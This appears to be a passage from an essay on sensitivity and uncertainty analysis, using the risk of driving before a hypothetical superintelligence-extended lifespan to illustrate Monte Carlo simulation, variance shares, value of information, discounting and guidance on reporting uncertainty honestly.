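Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs together and shows how often each result occurs, but it needs a probability distribution for each input. If every factor of ten within a range is equally likely, the lifespan has a one in four chance of being between 1,000 and 10,000 years, and the same chance of being between 1 million and 10 million. If the inputs are also independent, the median cost of a mile is $147, the mean is about $4,700, and the cost has a 5% chance of being below $1.

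The mean is hard to estimate because 82% of it comes from the one run in eight that has both a lifespan above a million years and a value above $2 million a year. With 100 runs, the estimated mean would typically be wrong by about 42%, and with 1,000 runs by about 13%. NICE suggests checking whether the results stabilize as the number of runs increases.

More runs reduce sampling error but don't correct a badly chosen range. If the longest possible lifespan is 100 million years instead of 10 million, the mean rises to about $38,000, while the median rises only to $465.

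The shape of each distribution matters as much. Treating every value within a range as equally likely favours long lifespans, even though it sounds neutral. It gives a 99% chance that the lifespan exceeds 100,000 years, because nearly all the numbers between 1,000 and 10 million are above 100,000. The mean cost rises from $4,700 to $88,000, and driving is the better choice in almost no runs.

NICE therefore says that analysts should base distributions on the available evidence or on a formal procedure for obtaining experts' estimates, rather than choosing them arbitrarily, and should repeat the simulation with any plausible alternatives. This advice is reasonable for the cost of a hospital bed, but experts asked about life after a singularity would also be guessing, and the average of their estimates would still be a guess.

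*How Useful Are Early Economic Models?* discusses a milder version of this problem. It criticises researchers for varying only one or two inputs at a time when they modelled new medical technologies. The researchers had argued that some kinds of uncertainty are difficult to express as probability distributions. That argument is much stronger when lifespan and survival odds are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Someone who accepts it can still use break-even values and grids, which don't require distributions.

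Simulations also go wrong if they ignore correlations. A superintelligence that was very good at helping people might make their lives both longer and better, so a long lifespan would tend to come with a high value per year. In the extreme case where the two always rise and fall together, the mean cost triples to about $14,700. The chance that driving is worthwhile also rises, from 5% to 14%, because short lifespans now come with low values per year. The median stays at $147, so reporting only the median would hide the change.

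### Shares of the variance

A simulation shows how uncertain the result is, but not which inputs are responsible. Saltelli and colleagues call the first question uncertainty analysis and the second sensitivity analysis, and found that many authors confuse them. To answer the second, analysts can divide up the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The share that belongs to an input X in a result Y is

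Var(E[Y | X])/Var(Y).

Here E[Y | X] is the average result when X is fixed and everything else varies. The formula gives the fraction of the variance in Y that learning X would remove on average.

The calculation is easy for a product counted in factors of ten. On a logarithmic scale, the variances of independent inputs add up. If all the distributions have the same shape, each variance is proportional to the square of the width of its range. Lifespan covers four factors of ten, value per year two, and the probabilities 0.95 and 0.78, so the share for lifespan is

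4²/(4² + 2² + 0.95² + 0.78²) ≈ 74%.

When the variance is calculated from the dollar value instead of its logarithm, the inputs also affect it in combination. A long lifespan adds far more dollars when each year is worth $20 million than when it is worth $200,000. Sobol' indices, the most common measures of how much each input contributes to the variance, therefore give each input two shares, one for its effect alone and one that also includes every combination it takes part in.

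| Input | Share in factors of ten | Share in dollars, alone | Share in dollars, with combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life afterwards | 74% | 20% | 83% |
| Value per year | 19% | 8% | 61% |
| Chance of reaching the transformation | 4% | 2% | 29% |
| Chance that it is good | 3% | 1% | 21% |

The shares in the last column add up to more than 100% because each input's share includes the effect of every combination it is part of. When the result is measured in dollars, less than a third of the variance comes from inputs acting alone. The rest comes from combinations of inputs, which one-at-a-time methods miss.

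Lifespan ranks first in every column, but its share depends on the range the analyst chose for it. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (Newman, Naha and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods and found the choice of ranges "particularly critical" for all of them. If the longest lifespan is 100,000 years, lifespan and value per year each cover two factors of ten, and each has a 42% share. An analyst who wanted a less uncertain result could get one by narrowing a range. Saltelli and colleagues recommend checking for this when a model affects policy.

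Variance also doesn't measure whether an input moves the result across the $1 threshold. A change from $1,000 to $100,000 a mile adds a lot of variance without affecting the decision. Monte Carlo filtering can address this by sorting the runs by the choice they support and comparing the inputs in each group. Of the runs that favour driving, 97% have a lifespan below 10,000 years, compared with 25% of all runs. Similarly, 97% have a value per year below $2 million, compared with half of all runs. The value per year therefore matters much more to the decision than its 19% share of the variance suggests.

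### The value of information

Value-of-information analysis asks how much better a person could choose if they knew more. Suppose someone has a 12% chance of a good long life and values each year at $500,000. They think the lifespan is 90% likely to be 1,000 years and 10% likely to be 10,000. A mile of driving then costs $0.60 in the first case and $6 in the second, so the average is

0.9 × $0.60 + 0.1 × $6 = $1.14.

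This is more than the $1 that driving is worth to them, so they should stay at home and gain nothing. If they could learn the lifespan first, they would drive in the 90% of cases where it is 1,000 years, and gain $0.40 a mile. Their average gain would be $0.36 a mile, which is the most they should pay for the information. That comes to $3,600 a year for someone who would drive 10,000 miles.

Now suppose the two possible lifespans are 10,000 years and 10 million years. The uncertainty has grown from a factor of ten to a factor of a thousand, but finding out which lifespan is correct has no value, because the person should stay at home whether driving costs $6 or $6,000 a mile.

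Applying this method to the full example, with the distributions from the simulation, shows that learning all four inputs exactly would be worth only about 2.5 cents a mile, because in 95% of cases the person would stay at home anyway. Learning only the lifespan would be worth nothing. Although lifespan accounts for 74% of the variance, it can't change the decision unless the person learns something else as well. Even if it turned out to be 1,000 years, the cost averaged over the other inputs would be $4.37 a mile, and the person would still stay at home. (This cost is higher than the $1.20 in the one-at-a-time table because the value per year now averages $4.3 million.)

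The result depends on what driving is worth. For an urgent trip worth $50 a mile, learning the lifespan would be worth about $8 a mile, since the person should drive if the lifespan is below about 11,400 years. Learning any other single input would still be worth nothing. Variance shares are the same for both trips, so they can't show which inputs are worth learning.

These calculations are routine in health economics. *Model parameter estimation and uncertainty analysis* (Briggs, Weinstein and Fenwick, 2012), the report of a joint task force of two professional societies, recommends the expected value of perfect information as the best way to present uncertainty about a decision, along with curves showing how likely a treatment is to be worth its cost. *Cost-effectiveness of early intervention in psychosis in Latin America* adds up this expected value over everyone in Chile whom the service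 would affect. Adding it up makes sense because one study can inform many decisions, and the same would be true for driving if the study were possible.

The value of perfect information is only an upper limit on what research is worth. A trial can measure how well a treatment works but not how long people will live after a singularity. Someone deciding whether to drive this year can't wait for that answer, so the analysis is more useful to them for identifying uncertainties they can ignore than for choosing what to study.

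### Errors in the model itself

All these methods vary the numbers that go into a formula, so their results depend on the formula being right. The driving formula counts every later year in full. If the person instead discounts later years at 3%, and those years start after a 40-year wait, the cost at the central values falls from $120 a mile to about one cent. Lifespan's share of the variance falls from 74% to almost nothing, because 1,000 years and 10 million years both count as about 10 years once the wait is included. Even with the other three inputs at their highest values, a mile costs only $1.08, so driving is now the better choice in nearly every run. The original simulation gave a 95% chance that driving was the worse choice, and more runs would have given the same result because they would have used the same formula.

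Simple estimates of the value of reducing extinction risk have a similar problem. According to Muñoz Morán, they are correct only in a few restricted scenarios, usually those where the risk and the value of each year stay constant. Trying many levels of constant risk would not show what happens if the risk later falls.

Weinstein, in ISPOR's *Uncertainty Of Modeling* (2012), says it is essential that an economic evaluation address a model's structure as well as its inputs. NICE asks analysts to rerun the calculation under a representative range of plausible structures. It also allows them to give each structure a probability and average the results, provided they explain the weights. For driving, weighting the versions with and without discounting equally gives about $60 a mile, nearly all of it from the version without discounting. Running the two separately is more informative because it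 shows that the decision depends on whether to discount. Neither approach accounts for a structure that nobody has thought of.

Varying all the inputs together catches some mistakes. Saltelli and colleagues say it usually reveals errors in the model, because unusual combinations of inputs expose faults in the code. This check could have exposed the 104% chance of reaching 40 in niplav's cryonics code. It would not have caught Zerner's missing zero, which made every result ten times too low, because an error that scales every result equally doesn't change the lengths of the bars on a logarithmic tornado chart or each input's share of the variance.

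## Reporting the sensitivity honestly

An analyst who knows which input decides the answer can still give readers the wrong impression by reporting only one figure. In the driving example, a mile's risk costs $120 without discounting but about one cent at a 3% discount rate.

### What to include

A recommendation should come with the inputs for which it holds. One sentence would have been enough for London in March 2022: someone with 50 years left to live who would lose 100 hours by leaving for a month should stay unless they think the risk is above 230 micromorts. A reader who believed Scoblic's estimate of 370 would have seen that they should leave. The break-even value of 230 is more useful to that reader than the expected loss of ten and a half hours, because they can compare it with their own estimate.

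The analyst should also explain where each range came from and whether they set it before seeing the result. In the driving example, the break-even lifespan is 833 years and the range starts at 1,000, so the advice to stay at home holds for every lifespan in the range. If the range started at 500 years, the advice would fail for lifespans below 833. An analyst who knows the break-even value can place the end of a range on either side of it, and readers can't detect this from the range alone. The analyst can remove this doubt by writing down the ranges and the reasons for them before running the calculation.

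When the mean and the median differ greatly, readers need both. In the simulation of driving, the mean was about $4,700 a mile and the median $147. Someone maximising expected value should use the mean, but should also know how much it depends on the longest and best lives.

Value choices need a separate place in the report because evidence can't settle them as it can a death rate. Two people who agree about every fact may still disagree about whether to discount later years or count future generations. Bostrom handles this well by stating whose interests count before his first formula and keeping the discount rate separate from the death rate, so a reader can reject one without changing the other.

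The list of omissions should include the conditions under which each one would matter. In *How much should we value life?*, Zerner leaves out about 100 ordinary years before the singularity, worth some $20 million, because they are negligible beside the $27 billion for the years after it. That is true without discounting. At a discount rate of 3%, however, the ordinary years are worth about $6 million and the later years only $2.7 million, so leaving out the ordinary years removes most of the total.

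Sometimes the calculation doesn't settle the question, and the analyst should say so in the summary. For someone who gives cryonics a 1% chance of working, the price is too high if a revived life lasts 50 years and a bargain if it lasts 1,000. Unless the analyst has evidence about which lifespan is more likely, a recommendation to sign up or not would only reflect their own guess.

### Common failures

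A single figure doesn't show how easily the advice could change. Quoting only Jones's baseline of 15.8% of GDP for AI safety, for example, leaves out that the best amount to spend was zero in a third of his simulation runs.

Headline figures are also hard to check without their inputs. Zerner opens his post by saying that the risk of driving costs about $250 a year for someone who expects to live 50 more years, and more like $25,000 for someone who expects to live 10,000. But 10,000 years is 200 times as long as 50, so at the same dollar value per year of life, the second figure should be $50,000. He may have rounded or used a different value, but readers can't tell from the comparison.

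Calling an estimate "conservative" can mislead when only some of its inputs are. Zerner said he tried to make his initial assumptions conservative, and described his $500,000 per year as "humble". But his first estimate left out the risk of extinction, and he gave every later year full weight. Bostrom says that launching superintelligence raises life expectancy at any risk below 97% "under these conservative assumptions". His lifespan of 1,400 years may well be conservative, but a longer one would hardly raise the threshold, while a 3% discount rate more than halves it. A cautious lifespan therefore doesn't protect the result against an error in the discount rate. It would be clearer to say, for each input, whether the chosen value favours the conclusion or works against it.

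Analysts often introduce false precision by copying a number straight from a spreadsheet. In its October 2022 update, Samotsvety lists a 5.303% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month, based on seven forecasts between 0.1% and 27%. That figure omits the highest and lowest forecasts, and including them lowers it to 4.0%, so even the first digit depends on the method. The group did round the figure to 5.3% in its summary and warned that its estimates were sensitive to individual forecasts. Readers would have learned more from "about 5%, with forecasters ranging from 0.1% to 27%" than from either 5.303% or 5.3%.

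A sensitivity analysis can look thorough while varying only inputs that have little effect on the result. Zerner himself warns against this, pointing out that changing the value of a year from $200,000 to $175,000 won't change anyone's mind about going to a restaurant, but changing a lifespan from 100 years to 1,000 might. The first change lowers the cost of a mile by an eighth, and the second raises it tenfold.

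The decisive input may also be missing from the list altogether. Zerner's formula has no discount rate, which is the same as setting it to zero. If the long life begins after a 40-year wait, then at a discount rate δ even an endless life counts as only

e^(−40δ)/δ years.

At the central values, the advice changes at a rate of about 0.11% a year, which corresponds to the break-even lifespan of 833 years. At any higher rate, driving is worthwhile however long the person would live. An analyst could vary all four of Zerner's inputs without discovering this.

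People often drop the conditions on a number when they repeat it, and sometimes the original author drops them first. Early in his post, Zerner writes, "I'll stop saying “as in expected value” moving forward". He then explains that his figure of 10,000 years comes from a 10% chance of living 100,000 years, and later discusses the claim that "you should expect to live for 10k years". That claim, read as ordinary English, is false on his own numbers, since nine people in ten would die after a normal lifespan and hardly anyone would live for about 10,000 years.

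People have also quoted Bostrom's 97% without its conditions. Because people usually quote single sentences, the surest protection is to put the main condition in the same sentence as the number. For example, a report could say, "Launching now rather than never would lengthen the average life of people alive today at any risk below 97%, or below 44% if they discount later years at 3%." A forecast also needs its date. Samotsvety published its update in early October 2022 and by 19 October had added a note that the estimates seemed "a bit out of date". Quoting its 0.02% chance of a strike on London without the month makes a forecast about one crisis look like a general fact about nuclear war.

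### Official rules

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for analysing regulations in Circular A-4. The version in force dates from 17 September 2003. OMB replaced it in November 2023 but reinstated it in a memorandum of 12 February 2025, as a January 2025 executive order (White House, 2025) required. The White House list of memoranda shows no later change up to June 2026.

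The circular applies to "economically significant" rules, which Graham, in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*, defined as generally having an annual effect of $100 million or more. Agencies must analyze uncertainty quantitatively for rules above $1 billion a year, a requirement that *Identifying the Analytical Implications of Alternative Regulatory Philosophies* traces to OMB's 2003 report. OMB's primer on the circular, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, treats describing the uncertainty in benefits, costs and net benefits as a separate step after discounting. The circular also recommends a break-even calculation when an agency can't quantify an important benefit. The agency calculates how small that benefit could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost.

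The 2003 and 2023 versions of Circular A-4 differ more in value choices than in methods. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 version used a default discount rate of 2%, allowed agencies to give more weight to benefits for poorer people, and recommended a global perspective. The 2003 version uses rates of 3% and 7%. A benefit a century from now counts about 120 times as much at 2% as at 7%, so the same rule can pass under one version and fail under the other on identical evidence. An agency that reported only its final figure would hide the reason for the difference.

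Other US bodies have similar requirements. In its guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks analysts to report expected values, upper and lower bounds, and both the studies that support an estimate and those that don't. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Principles of Risk Analysis for Water Resources* (2017) calls for ranges with their likelihoods when possible, and for every decision document to explain how uncertainty affects the results.

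The main standard in health economics is the 28-item checklist in *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, 2022). Under it, authors should report every input with its range, source and assumed distribution, give the discount rate and the reason for it, and show how the choice of rate and time horizon affects the findings. They should also disclose who paid for the work, and say whether they wrote an analysis plan and where readers can find it. A dated plan would let readers check whether authors chose the ranges before seeing the result.

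For decisions like the ones compared here, the checklist leaves gaps. It covers mean values but not medians, and the effect of uncertainty but not a break-even value. That is reasonable for a new drug, where the mean and the median may be fairly close, but here someone could follow it and report the $4,700 mile without the $147. Completing the checklist also doesn't make an analysis good. Husereau and colleagues strongly discourage using it to score studies, and they cite a sample of 50 articles that referred to the earlier version, in which only 42% used it appropriately.

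*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report on Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports uncertainty. Report authors rate their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. When they can estimate a probability, they also use words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

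The separate confidence rating would improve most of the calculations so far. On the IPCC scale, the chance of a fatal crash per mile would have very high confidence because it is based on tens of thousands of deaths a year. The chance that a superintelligence will be good would have low or very low confidence because it is based on opinion. The probability words are much less useful here because the lowest one, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. It would have applied to Samotsvety's March 2022 estimate of the chance of a nuclear strike on London within a month, and also to a chance of one in 10 billion.

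### Incredible certitude

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has argued for years that official analysts express far more certainty than their evidence supports. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he describes exact predictions that depend on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office's 2010 estimate that health-care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office gave no range, although the answer depended on how people, employers and insurers would respond to a law not yet in effect.

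Manski names several forms of the problem. Conventional certitude is a prediction that people agree to treat as true, as Congress does with the budget office's estimates. Duelling certitudes are contradictory predictions from analysts who make different strong assumptions. Wishful extrapolation means applying a result from one setting to a very different one without good reason. An extreme case is taking the price people pay to protect a few more decades of life and multiplying it by 100,000 years.

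These criticisms are based on what Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility, that a conclusion becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger. He recommends starting with weak assumptions that most people would accept, even if they give a wide range, and then showing how much each stronger assumption narrows it. The next table does this for driving, using the ranges from the earlier example. Each row keeps the assumptions from the rows above it.

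| Assumption added | Cost of a mile | Advice if the mile is worth $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate between 0 and 3%, other inputs anywhere in their ranges | Less than a cent to $1.1 million | Unclear |
| No discounting | $0.02 to $1.1 million | Unclear |
| Each later year is worth $500,000 | $0.05 to $27,000 | Unclear |
| The chance of a good long life is 24% | $1.20 to $12,000 | Stay at home |
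| That life lasts 100,000 years | $120 | Stay at home |

The final assumption makes the answer look far more exact but doesn't change the advice, and it has the least evidence. The analyst should therefore leave it out and claim only that the life would last at least 1,000 years.

The order of the rows matters. If the analyst assumed a life of 100,000 years right after ruling out discounting, the lowest possible cost would be $2 and the advice would be clear without the other two assumptions. The analyst should therefore list each set of assumptions that is enough to support the advice, so that readers can decide whether they believe any of them. Both of these sets depend on the decision not to discount.

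### How readers respond to uncertainty

Many analysts fear that people will stop trusting them if they admit how uncertain a number is. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including a replication with a national sample and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read short texts about subjects such as unemployment and global warming. Some saw only a number, some saw the number with a numeric range, and others read a sentence saying that the true figure could be higher or lower.

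People who read about the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Verbal statements accounted for most of the drop, perhaps because readers can see from a range how wrong a number might be, but have to imagine it when given a vague warning. This is encouraging for analysts who have a range to report.

Saying explicitly that the evidence is poor reduces trust more clearly. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* (2021), Schneider, Freeman and colleagues showed 2,140 Americans information about whether eye protection reduces infection. Participants told that the evidence was low quality trusted the information about a quarter of a standard deviation less than those told nothing about its quality. Those told that it was high quality responded much like those told nothing.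 People seem to assume evidence is good unless told otherwise. The lower trust was appropriate, because the evidence was less reliable than the other readers supposed.

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that included risks, benefits and uncertainties. British participants found the balanced message about Covid vaccines as trustworthy as the persuasive one, and the balanced message about nuclear power more trustworthy. But those who read the persuasive message about nuclear power were more likely to vote in favour of nuclear power. An advocate may therefore win more support with the less trusted message, which is a reason to be wary of judging a report by how many people it persuades.

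Replacing numbers with words can also mislead readers. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports how people in 24 countries understood the IPCC's probability phrases. Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they overestimated the probability meant by "very unlikely". Printing the numeric range beside the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the official meanings.

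These experiments measured trust, interpretation and willingness to act, but readers didn't have to use a range that spanned several orders of magnitude and included a point where the advice reversed. Readers might respond to "$0.02 to $1.1 million" by ignoring the analysis. A useful experiment would give one group that range, another the break-even lifespan and a third a single figure, then test whether people with the same beliefs make the same choice in all three groups.

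### Paralysis and picking numbers

Manski likes to retell a story in which an economist gives President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson replies, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Someone with a decision due soon may sympathize with Johnson. If an analyst says a mile could cost two cents or a million dollars, the estimate seems to be no help in deciding.

The width of a range matters only if the advice changes within it. If it does, a single number leads to a decision only by hiding the reason for doubt. It is better to look for an option that works reasonably well at both ends of the range, as planning to leave London at an early warning sign did.

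The worry that readers will pick whichever number they like has more merit. A range of five orders of magnitude can support almost any prior opinion, and interested parties can use uncertainty as an excuse. The EPA gave uncertainty as its reason for no longer putting a money value on some health benefits. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency said that its earlier comparisons had conveyed more certainty than was warranted, but that it would still quantify emissions reductions. One law professor said the change amounted to treating environmental safeguards as having essentially no benefits.

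EPA's stated reason resembles Manski's criticism, but the remedy is nearly the opposite of his. He would report the range. Circular A-4's break-even question was available too, and would have shown how small the health benefits had to be before the rule failed to justify its cost. (Mondaq also notes that the Clean Air Act tells EPA to set standards without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits, so removing the figures need not weaken any standard.)

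When analysts report single figures, people can still choose the answer they like by choosing among analysts. Published odds for cryonics run from 0.04% to 29%, and each estimate looks definite by itself. A range at least shows the disagreement in one place. It also helps to explain why some parts of the range are more plausible than others and to include a central estimate, which a 2006 OMB proposal quoted by the National Academies asked risk assessors to provide whenever possible.

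Readers should be free to choose some inputs but not all of them. No data can prove a person's discount rate wrong, so it makes sense for readers to insert their own. But someone who sets the death rate per mile at a tenth of the official figure needs evidence of unusually safe driving. Samotsvety published every forecaster's number and a template in which readers could enter their own probabilities. A reader can still pick a convenient number there, but has to do it openly and can see how much it changes the answer.

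### A model report on driving

The left-hand column below is a complete report of about 150 words. The right-hand column explains the purpose of each line.

| Report | Purpose of the line |
|---|---|
| If a mile of driving is worth $1 to you, don't drive, provided that you count later years in full and expect more than about 830 of them after superintelligence. | Gives the recommendation, its main condition and the break-even lifespan in one sentence, so that nobody can easily quote one without the others. |
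| This assumes a 24% chance of reaching those years and values each at $500,000. | States the inputs held fixed. With a 1% chance, the break-even lifespan would be 20,000 years. |
| If you discount later years by more than about 0.11% a year, drive. | Gives the break-even value of the deciding input. Above this rate, the advice is the same for every lifespan. |
| At 100,000 years, a mile's risk costs about $100 without discounting and about one cent at 3% a year. | Shows the effect of a value choice separately from the facts, and rounds $120 because the lifespan is a guess. |
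| Across all the ranges tested, without discounting, the median cost is about $150 and the mean about $5,000. | Warns readers that a few extreme combinations produce most of the average. |
| The death rate comes from government statistics, the 24% from surveys and judgement, and the lifespans from guesses made after the first result. | Separates strong evidence from weak, and admits that the analyst already knew Zerner's answer when choosing the lifespans. |
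| The figures leave out injuries, the risks of travelling another way and the years before superintelligence. | Lists omissions that could matter. At a 3% discount rate, the last one is worth more than everything included. |
| Nothing here shows whether you should discount, so the calculation doesn't settle whether to drive. | Tells readers which decision remains theirs. |
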